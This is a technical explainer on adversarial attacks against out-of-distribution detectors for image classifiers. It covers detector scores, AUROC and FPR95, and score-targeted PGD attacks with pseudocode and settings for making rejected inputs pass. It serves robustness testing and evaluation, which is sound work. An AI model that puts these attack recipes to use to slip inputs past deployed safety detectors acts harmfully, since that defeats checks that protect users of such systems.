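# Attacking the score of an out-of-distribution detector: how the attack works, how to test for it, and whether near or far inputs are more vulnerable

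## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it can be fooled

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research is on image classification, where images from the classes and source of the training data are in-distribution (ID) and images from elsewhere are OOD. The detector works beside a classifier and gives every image a score, and the system refuses to classify images whose score is too high. A neural network computes the score, so anyone who has the network can work out how changing each pixel affects it. An attacker can then lower a rejected image's score below the limit with changes too small to notice. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that even the strongest detectors of the time fail under such an attack.

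Classifiers need a detector because they have no output for "none of these". The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A network trained only on digits will therefore assign some digit to a photograph of a horse, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They worried that classifiers would fail without warning, for instance that a medical model would issue confident diagnoses in cases that a doctor should review.

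### Encoder, score and threshold

The encoder is the network that turns an image x into logits, or into an embedding z, a list of numbers from a late layer. A score s(x) reduces that output to a single number, and the system rejects x as OOD if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning they only add a score to a trained classifier and don't change the classifier itself.

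The threshold usually comes from ID data alone, because nobody can collect a sample of every unusual input the detector will meet. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold so that a high fraction of ID images pass.

Four scores recur in the literature on attacks. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. With pₖ(x) for the probability of class k, and a minus sign so that higher means more OOD:

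s(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x)

Softmax throws information away. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) give the same top probability, 0.976, because only the differences between logits count. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall size. With fₖ(x) for the logit of class k and T for a temperature, normally 1:

s(x) = −T · log ∑ₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

The two sets of logits now score −5.02 and −10.02, so the weaker set counts as more OOD. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The classifier gave an ID photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant pathology, still uses the same form of the energy score.

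The other two scores work on the embedding. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding μₖ of each training class and one covariance matrix C that all classes share. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = minₖ MDₖ(z), where MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

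This is strictly a squared distance, but researchers call it a distance. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary little.

That weighting has a cost. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the distance into its separate directions for a network that had learned CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 classes, and compared CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 images. The 120 directions of largest variance told the two apart. The remaining directions gave about the same distance for both, and their sum swamped the useful part. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance MD₀ to a single Gaussian that ignores class labels and covers all the ID data:

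s(x) = minₖ [MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)]

Directions that don't help distinguish the classes roughly cancel. But RMD's gain over MD depends on the encoder. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, a large pretrained image model, on CIFAR-100, plain MD did slightly better than RMD. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 models and traced much of the uneven performance of Mahalanobis scores to embeddings whose lengths vary too much to fit the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every embedding to the same length helps.

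Papers disagree about the sign of the score. Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues define confidence scores, where higher means more ID. Fort prints the MD score with a minus sign, but his plots show the distance without it, with typical CIFAR-100 images (ID) near 1,000 and CIFAR-10 images (OOD) near 2,800. Someone who copied the printed formula into attack code and then lowered the score would move an OOD image further from the ID data. From here on, a higher score means more OOD, whatever sign the original paper used.

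### Near-OOD and far-OOD

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane is a near-OOD input. Airplane is a new class, but the photograph has the same size, style and origin as the training images, because both datasets are subsets of a larger one, Tiny Images. A cropped photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset is a far-OOD input, because its content is new and its texture and colour also differ from those of the training images.

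OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for these detectors, uses the same contrast. Its first version (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined near-OOD sets as differing from the ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious change of domain. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives nearly the same definitions. OpenOOD's current near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and its far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, textures and Places365 (scenes).

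ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that distance in meaning is hard to define, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) labels a dataset near-OOD if detectors perform badly on it. Near-OOD images in ImageNet tests are therefore harder to detect by construction, even before an attack. The labels also differ between methods. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists the datasets that each detector's developers used, and the nature photographs of iNaturalist count as near-OOD for NNGuide but far-OOD for SCALE.

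Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. In the CIFAR-100 results of Zhang and colleagues, MSP detects near-OOD images slightly better than far-OOD ones, while MD, as expected, detects far-OOD images much better.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Detection papers report two numbers above all, and ten invented images are enough to compute both.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
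| Five ID images | 10, 20, 30, 55, 60 |
| Five OOD images, clean | 50, 70, 80, 90, 100 |
| The same OOD images after an attack | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. On the clean images, the OOD image scores higher in 23 of the pairs. In the other two, the OOD image scores 50 and the ID images score 55 and 60. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%.

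FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, the threshold must accept all five to reach 95%, so τ = 60. One of the five clean OOD images falls below τ, so FPR95 is 20%.

After the attack, the OOD image scores higher in only 9 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 36%. An AUROC of 50% would mean that the score does not help distinguish OOD images from ID images. Below 50%, the detector rates the typical OOD image as more normal than an ID image. Reversing the detector's decisions would not fix this, because it would then accept clean OOD images and reject ID images. FPR95 has already reached 100% and cannot rise further, but a stronger attack would keep lowering the AUROC towards zero.

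A detector's AUROC can fall below 50% without an attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 38.22% for the RankFeat method on the far-OOD images of a 200-class ImageNet benchmark. A report of an attack therefore needs to include the detector's AUROC on clean inputs.

The two metrics can also rank detectors in opposite orders. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that energy lets through fewer OOD images than MSP (an FPR95 of 35.59% against 48.49%) but has the lower AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) also depends on which images count as positives. Liu and colleagues count ID images as positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images, which makes FPR95 the share of ID images that the system rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. In the clean example that would be 40%, not 20%. AUROC doesn't depend on this choice because,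 as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it stays the same if one swaps the classes and flips the sign of the score.

### Small changes to pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. The budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, which limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of one level.

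Such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model that has n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·n. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by 1/255 in this way raises the output by about twelve times the average weight size. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

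Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of some objective J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x))

Networks are not linear, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

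xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ)) )

Here Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, so they treat PGD as close to the best that an attacker with gradients can do. They measured classification loss, though, so the finding may not hold for an OOD score.

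In both formulas, J was originally the classification loss, and following its gradient gives a loss attack. A score attack replaces J with the OOD score s, using a plus sign to raise the score and a minus sign to lower it. Lee and colleagues used the gradient of the score for defence in 2018. Before scoring each image, their detector moves it one small signed step towards the nearest class. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this step alone cut the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting from about 45% to 8%. An attacker who wants an OOD image to be accepted takes much the same step, but only on that image.

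Computing these gradients requires white-box access, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes as full knowledge of the system. For an MD detector, that includes the encoder's weights, the class means and the covariance matrix. The attack is harder with only query access, where the attacker can submit images and read the answers. Evaluations usually use white-box tests because these assume the stronger attacker.

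### Three attacks that often get confused

"Adversarial robustness" of an OOD detector can mean robustness to any of three different attacks. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on OOD inputs and adversarial examples, has a diagram showing all three.

| Attack | Starting image | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Class change | ID | The classifier gives a wrong class |
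| OOD→ID | OOD | s(x + δ) ≤ τ, so the detector accepts the image |
| ID→OOD | ID | s(x + δ) > τ, so the detector rejects the image |

Here δ is the perturbation, which must stay within the budget. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates the OOD→ID attack with a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. If an attacker alters the camera feed so that the fog passes as ordinary road, the car keeps its speed. The ID→OOD attack makes the system refuse inputs it could have handled. A tester can also run both attacks together, raising ID scores while lowering OOD scores. The paper calls this strictly harder for the detector, because the gap between ID and OOD scores closes from both sides and the budget in effect doubles.

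Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish two lines of research. *Robust OOD detection* means that the detector still correctly labels an image as ID or OOD after someone perturbs the image to fool it in either direction. *Unified robustness* means that a single method handles both attacks that change the classifier's predicted class and clean OOD images, with no attack on the detector itself.

Whether a detector's output counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog and the detector rejects it, the detector has succeeded if the aim was to make the classifier answer "cat", but failed if the aim was to get the photograph rejected. Lee and colleagues report that their Mahalanobis detector caught 95.8% of the images from one strong class-change attack on CIFAR-10, while still accepting 95% of normal images. This result measures unified robustness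 and doesn't show what happens when the attacker targets the Mahalanobis distance itself. Lorenz and colleagues criticize the field for blurring the two meanings of robustness, and they place their own tests of 16 post-hoc detectors under unified robustness. Their results therefore show how well those detectors notice attacks on the classifier, but not whether an attacker can make an OOD image pass.

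## Choosing what to attack: the detection score or the classification loss

Standard attack code perturbs an image to raise a classifier's loss. An attacker who wants an OOD image accepted has to lower its OOD score instead, and a perturbation that does one often fails to do the other. The two attacks can differ by a single line of code. A tester who gets that line wrong can make a weak detector look strong, because the attack doesn't target the score that decides whether an image is accepted.

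### An OOD image has no correct label

The usual classification loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class. An image of a house number has no correct class in a classifier whose classes are things like airplane, bird and truck. A tester who runs standard attack code on that image has to invent a label, and the choice of label determines what the attack does.

The obvious substitute is the class k that the classifier predicts. The loss is then −log pₖ, and the MSP score is −pₖ. Their gradients are closely related:

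∇(−log pₖ) = −∇pₖ / pₖ and ∇s = −∇pₖ

The factor 1/pₖ is positive, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and raising the loss also raises the MSP score. Standard PGD therefore starts by pushing the OOD image towards rejection, the opposite of the attacker's goal. With a large enough budget, the image may cross into another class and receive a confident prediction there, so the same code can fail at a small budget and succeed at a larger one. Reversing the sign, so that the attack lowers the loss for the predicted class, turns it into the score attack on MSP.

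That repair doesn't fully work for the energy score. Raising every logit by the same amount is an effective way to make an image pass an energy detector, but it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the cross-entropy has no gradient in that direction. The cross-entropy is even less closely linked to the Mahalanobis distance, because that distance doesn't use the logits.

Researchers who attack detectors therefore write a new objective for each kind of score. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) has one algorithm for softmax scores and another for Mahalanobis scores. Its softmax attack pushes OOD images towards high confidence and ID images towards equal probabilities for all classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) adapts Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD was designed to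 attack ID images, so the paper replaces its objective with the classifier's confidence.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used separate attacks to test classification and detection. They measured classification robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers. For most of their detection tests, they used PGD on the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. They adapted the attack for ATOM and ATD, two detectors in their comparison that have their own detection outputs.

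An attack's objective doesn't have to match the detection score exactly if the two move together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked entropy but scored most models with GEN, a similar score that is more sensitive to small deviations. One of those models had learned from extra outlier images to spread its probabilities when unsure. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC fell from 90.63% to 0.18% when they attacked the OOD images with a budget of 8/255. Attacking entropy worked against GEN there because both depend on how spread out the same probabilities are.

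### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. There are two classes, with means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the covariance matrix is the identity, so MD is the squared Euclidean distance to the nearer mean. The classifier's logits are 2z₁ and −2z₁, so it uses only the first coordinate. The detector rejects any input with a squared distance above 10.

An OOD image is at (2, 4). Its squared distance to the nearer mean is 0² + 4² = 16, so the detector rejects it. The classifier gives the first class a probability of 99.97%, the same as at the class mean, because the two points have the same first coordinate.

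| Move from (2, 4) | New point | Squared distance | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit against the classifier | (1, 4) | 1 + 16 = 17 | Rejects |
| Four units against the classifier | (−2, 4) | 0 + 16 = 16 | Rejects |
| One unit towards higher confidence | (3, 4) | 1 + 16 = 17 | Rejects |
| One unit down the score | (2, 3) | 0 + 9 = 9 | Accepts |

The loss gradient points along the first axis, while the gradient of the score at (2, 4) is (0, 8), along the second. No step along the first axis can get the image accepted, because the second coordinate alone adds 16 to the score. Four units along the first axis are enough to change the predicted class, so a tester could report that the attack fooled the classifier but not the detector, even though a one-unit step against the score gradient would get the image accepted.

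The example also shows why the attack has to fit the score. MSP and RMD both accept the point (2, 4) before any attack, MSP because the classifier is so confident there. With equal numbers of images in the two classes, the single Gaussian over all ID data has mean (0, 0) and variances 5 and 1, so its distance at (2, 4) is 4/5 + 16 = 16.8. Subtracting this from the class distance of 16 gives an RMD of −0.8, the same as at the class mean (2, 0). The subtraction cancels the second coordinate, which is the only one that marks the point as unusual.

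In a real network, an attacker can move the embedding only by changing pixels. If H is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding z with respect to the pixels, the two pixel gradients are Hᵀ∇_z s and Hᵀ∇_z J. These can fail to be perpendicular even when ∇_z s and ∇_z J are, because a pixel change that shifts one coordinate of the embedding usually shifts others too. A loss attack on a real image will therefore change MD somewhat, but nothing in the attack ensures that MD decreases.

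### Directions that the classifier ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found something close to the two-coordinate example in a trained network. They took the 512-number embeddings of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted the directions of the embedding space by how much the training data vary along them, from most to least. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using all 512 directions and equally accurate using only the first nine. Using the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

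For detection, the pattern was nearly reversed. With SVHN as OOD, MD on all directions had an AUROC of 93.92%. The AUROC was 94.05% with only the 503 directions that are almost useless for classification, and 88.09% with only the nine useful ones. When Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped the class labels and measured the distance to one overall mean, the AUROC stayed at 93.92%. They concluded that Lee and colleagues, who derived the Mahalanobis score from a model of classification, were mistaken about why it works.

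MD is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the embedding's deviation from the nearest class mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data in that direction. Its gradient along direction i is 2yᵢ/λᵢ, so a deviation of 1 gives a gradient of 0.5 where the variance is 4, and of 200 where it is 0.01. The score attack therefore pushes the embedding hardest along the low-variance directions, which a loss attack is unlikely to target.

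The mismatch may be smaller for near-OOD images. When Ren and colleagues compared CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, the directions that separated the datasets were those of largest variance, which are also the most likely to matter for classification. A loss attack might therefore disturb the useful part of the score more than it would for SVHN. This is an inference from two experiments on clean images. A tester can check it for a given model by computing the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradients of the loss and the score.

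### What loss attacks do to the scores

Lorenz and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of loss attacks against detectors. They attacked the classifier on ID test images and measured whether 16 post-hoc detectors gave the attacked images higher scores than clean ones, which here counts as a success for the detector. On ImageNet-1K, the full thousand-class dataset, they attacked a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, and PGD succeeded against the classifier on 99.97% of images. The table gives the AUROC of four scores under PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

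| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| RMD | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% |
| MSP | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% |

The PGD results for MSP and energy are far worse than guessing. The energy result of 0.12% means that an attacked image has a higher energy score than a clean one in about one pair out of 800. PGD did not use either score, so its effect on them is a side effect of the attack, as a three-class example shows. Suppose that the first class is correct and the clean image has logits (5, 1, 0).

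| Stage of the attack | Logits | Loss | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (5, 1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| At the boundary between two classes | (3, 3, 0) | 0.72 | 0.488 | −3.72 |
| Far past the boundary | (−2, 12, 0) | 14.00 | 1.000 | −12.00 |

At the decision boundary, the classifier's confidence is low, and both MSP and energy correctly rate the image as more OOD than the clean one. But PGD continues as long as it can increase the loss, which it does by making the classifier more confident in the wrong class. Far past the boundary, both scores rate the image as less OOD than the clean one. Kamoi and Kobayashi warned in 2020 that detectors based on confidence may fail against attacks that directly manipulate confidence. The DeepFool results fit this explanation, since DeepFool stops soon after the class changes, where confidence is low, and both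 scores then do somewhat better than chance.

MD does well against PGD for a different reason, which is that it magnifies deviations along the low-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that even FGSM images vary more than ID images along these directions. Lorenz and colleagues also attribute MD's performance to its use of the covariance.

But the 99.95% does not show that Mahalanobis detectors catch adversarial examples in general. On the same network, MD is no better than chance against FGSM and DeepFool, and on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet, its AUROC under PGD is 84.48%.

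Lorenz and colleagues print identical results for two different set-ups, ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18 and ImageNet-1K with a Swin-T transformer. This looks like a copying error, so their ResNet-50 results are safer to cite. Their PGD results, however, differ greatly from those of Gursoy and Mansard (2026), who also attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with a budget of 4/255 in *TriScore*. Under PGD, *TriScore* reports AUROCs of 57.37% for MSP and 49.37% for energy, while Lorenz and colleagues report 4.08% and 0.12%. The two papers' results are close for the other attacks. Under FGSM, *TriScore* reports 70.85% for MSP and 73.49% for energy, almost the same as Lorenz and colleagues, and the DeepFool results are within three points.

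The gap appears for PGD and for a version of PGD that alters one patch of the image, but not for FGSM or DeepFool. This would make sense if the PGD runs of Lorenz and colleagues went much further past the class boundary, but neither paper tests this. In both papers, logit scores don't detect PGD attacks on this classifier, and how badly they fail seems to depend on PGD's settings.

These results don't show how hard it is to hide an OOD image, because the attacker never tries to lower a detector's score. MD's 99.95% doesn't mean it can withstand an attacker who does. When Fort followed the gradient of the MD score on a Vision Transformer, MD's AUROC fell from 97.98% to 41.33% at a budget of 1/255. A robust classifier doesn't guarantee a robust detector either. Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a small example in which training against loss attacks protected the classifier's answers but still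 let perturbed OOD inputs pass.

Lorenz and colleagues propose a four-level roadmap for testing detectors:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against FGSM because it takes only one step.
2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet-1K.
3. Work out a strategy for countering attacks. They warn that an attacker can approximate the gradients of a defence and so get around it.
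4. Try adaptive attacks, or perturb OOD images until they pass as ID.

They want every new detector to reach level 1, and don't regard level 4 as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. This order doesn't help anyone worried about OOD images getting through, because the relevant attack appears only at the last level. When the score is differentiable, that attack is no harder to run than level 1, since the tester only has to replace the loss with the score in the PGD code.

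### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker may also want the classifier to mislabel an ID image without the detector flagging it. This requires the gradients of both the classification loss and the detection score. Gursoy and Mansard tested this attack on their own detector, TriScore, which combines three signals from a trained classifier: a version of the energy score, a measure of how close the prediction is to changing, and a measure of how much the prediction varies when the image is flipped or cropped. The detector gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image.

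Against ten ordinary attacks on the classifier, TriScore had a higher mean AUROC than all 15 detectors in the comparison, on each of four networks. The means were modest, from 62.11% to 72.04%. Gursoy and Mansard then gave the attacker full access to the detector. At each step the attack computes the gradient of the cross-entropy for the true label and the gradient of the TriScore value s, scales each to length one, and combines them:

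d = ∇J/‖∇J‖ − λ · ∇s/‖∇s‖

The attack then moves the image along the sign of d. The weight λ sets how strongly the attack favors evading the detector, and λ = 0 gives a pure classifier attack. The raw gradients can differ greatly in size, so without scaling, the same λ would give evasion a different relative weight on each image.

The appendix reports that Gursoy and Mansard ran 40 steps of PGD without restarts on 2,000 ID images per network, with a budget of 4/255. One part of TriScore divides by the size of a gradient. Differentiating that divisor would require second derivatives, so the attack recomputes it at each step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. They also checked that their differentiable copy of TriScore gave the same score distributions on clean images as the real detector.

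They measure success as the share of images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean ID images. The last column of the table is the classifier's error rate before any attack, calculated from the appendix's counts of correctly classified images.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Error rate without attack |
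|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

A small weight on the score is enough for the attack to change the class and evade the detector. At λ = 0.25 the loss gradient still dominates, but the score gradient determines the direction of the change at pixels where the loss gradient is small. Changing the class of an undefended image takes much less than the full budget, which probably leaves enough of the budget to evade the detector as well.

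The success rate drops sharply at high λ because the attack stops changing the class. At λ = 4, the score gradient is four times as long as the loss gradient and determines the sign of their sum at most pixels. The image moves deeper into the region that the detector accepts but keeps its original label. The success rates at λ = 4 are within three points of the error rates without an attack, so most of the remaining successes are images that the classifier already got wrong. A tester who tried only λ = 4 would conclude that TriScore resists adaptive attacks.

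On images the classifier initially got right, the attack at the best λ changed the predicted class at least 99.7% of the time on every network. The detector limited the attack, mainly on ViT-B/16, where 85.1% of the images escaped detection. Even that figure is a lower limit, because each image got one run with one value of λ, and a real attacker could try several values on each image and keep whichever worked.

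The results at λ = 0 are harder to interpret. If the pure classifier attack changed nearly every label, the 16.3% on Swin-T means that TriScore flagged more than four-fifths of the images. But in another test in the same appendix, at the same threshold, TriScore flagged only 6.8% of Swin-T images from the ten ordinary attacks together. Its AUROC under ordinary PGD on Swin-T was 62.87%, whereas a detector that caught four-fifths of attacked images while rejecting 5% of clean ones would have an AUROC of at least 76%. These figures are inconsistent unless the attack at λ = 0 behaved very differently from ordinary PGD. The jump from 16.3% to 99.3% may therefore exaggerate what the score gradient adds. This doesn't affect the finding that the best λ defeats the detector on all four networks.

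Gursoy and Mansard accept this result and claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector. They also ran five other detectors, including MSP and energy, on the images they had perturbed to fool TriScore, and each detector missed at least 99% of them. All five use the classifier's outputs or gradients, so the result doesn't show whether a distance-based detector such as MD would also miss these images.

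### Matching the objective to the aim

Hiding an OOD image is simpler than the attack on TriScore, because there is no true label to avoid and no λ to tune. The attacker needs the classification loss only if they also care which class the image gets.

| Attacker's aim | Starting image | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Get the image accepted | OOD | Lower s |
| Get the image accepted as a chosen class | OOD | Lower s and lower the loss for that class |
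| Get the image rejected | ID | Raise s |
| Get a wrong class, with no detector in use | ID | Raise the loss for the true class |
| Get a wrong class without detection | ID | Raise the loss for the true class and lower s |

An attacker who wants a particular class may need a much larger perturbation. In the two-coordinate example, the OOD point at (2, 4) needs to move only one unit, to (2, 3), for the detector to accept it as the first class. To pass as the second class, it must also cross to the other side. It could move to (−1, 3), whose squared distance from the mean at (−2, 0) is exactly 10, but that takes three units along the first axis and one along the second. With an MSP detector, the attacker can pursue both goals at once, because raising the probability of the chosen class far enough changes the label and lowers the score together.

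## Running the attack: steps, settings and common failures

A score attack takes little more than ten lines of code. Mistakes in those lines usually weaken the attack without crashing the program. A weak attack leaves the AUROC high, which makes the detector look robust even if it isn't.

### The procedure

The tester should first write down each attack's direction in words: OOD→ID lowers s, and ID→OOD raises it. Names like "min" and "max" are ambiguous because papers disagree about the sign of the score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) calls its two attacks PGD-min and PGD-max. Its score is higher for ID images, so PGD-max is the OOD→ID attack. The names are easy to mix up even within the paper. One of its comparison detectors, ODIN, shifts each image slightly towards higher confidence before scoring it. For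 CIFAR-100 at ε = 4/255, the results table gives ODIN an AUROC of 27.76% under PGD-min and 31.36% under PGD-max, but the text swaps the two figures and concludes that PGD-max hurts ODIN more.

With d = −1 for OOD→ID and d = +1 for ID→OOD, one step of the attack is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + d · α · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ)) )

This is the earlier PGD update with the score in place of the loss, except that Π now also keeps each pixel value in the valid range from 0 to 1. The full attack, with T steps and R random starts, looks like this:

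```
d = -1 for OOD→ID, +1 for ID→OOD

for each image x:
    best = x
    repeat R times:
        x_adv = clip(x + uniform noise in [-ε, ε], 0, 1)
        repeat T times:
            g = gradient of J at x_adv with respect to the pixels
            x_adv = x_adv + d · α · sign(g)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - ε, x + ε)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
            if d · s(x_adv) > d · s(best):
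                best = x_adv
    record best and s(best)
```

The attack follows the gradient of a function J, which is normally the score s itself. If s has poor gradients, a tester can use another function that rises and falls with s. The tester should still use s to choose the best image, because the detector compares s with τ.

With a fixed step size, the attack eventually overshoots the lowest point and moves back and forth around it, so the last image is often not the best one. The algorithms in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* return the last perturbation. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* instead keeps the worst case for each image across all its attacks.

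A tester who only wants to know whether an image gets past τ can stop the attack as soon as it does. When measuring AUROC, the tester should run all the steps, because lowering the score further still changes how the image ranks against ID images.

### Budget, step size and number of steps

Published attacks on detectors vary a great deal in strength.

| Source | Budget ε | Steps | Step size α | Random starts |
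|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* | 1/255 | 10 | 1/255 | 1 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 8/255 | 40 | 0.5/255 | 1 |
| *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* | 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.03 for SVHN, 0.3 for MNIST | 500 | Adaptive | 5 |

A pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range must change by 2ε to reach the other, so T·α should be at least 2ε. Lyons Keenan and colleagues allow 2.5ε (40 steps of 0.5/255). If α is too large, the attack can't make fine adjustments. With α equal to ε, for example, a pixel that has reached the edge of its range can afterwards only take the values −ε, 0 and +ε relative to the original.

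An attack has enough steps when adding more no longer changes the result. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on their own detector, with α set to 2.5ε/T. Under the OOD→ID attack, its average AUROC was 80.15% with 5 steps, 79.59% with 40 and 79.56% with 120. Forty steps were enough for that detector, but they had trained it against PGD, which tends to make a score smooth and easy to descend, so a different model may need more.

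A tester can look for the smallest ε that gets each image accepted, instead of fixing ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of attacks on classifiers, raises ε until the attack succeeds and then narrows it down with a binary search. The same search works for a detector, with s(x′) ≤ τ as the test of success.

### What one step does to the score

Let g be the gradient of s at x. For a small perturbation δ,

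s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∑ᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each δᵢ can be anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), which makes it −ε|gᵢ|. Summing over all pixel values gives the effect of one full sign step:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) − ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. To first order, no other perturbation within the budget lowers the score more.

For example, an image with three pixel values might have a score of 16 and a score gradient g = (400, −250, 50), whose L1 norm is 700, while the detector's threshold is 13.5. With ε = 1/255, the sign step changes the pixels by (−ε, +ε, −ε) and lowers the score by about 700/255 = 2.75, to 13.25, so the detector accepts the image. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that the largest change is also 1/255, would lower the score by only about 2.21, to 13.79, and the detector would still reject the image.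 To reach the threshold with the sign step, the attacker needs an ε of about (16 − 13.5)/700 = 0.0036, or 0.9/255.

If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image have gradients of the same size, the sign step moves the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random changes of ±ε typically do.

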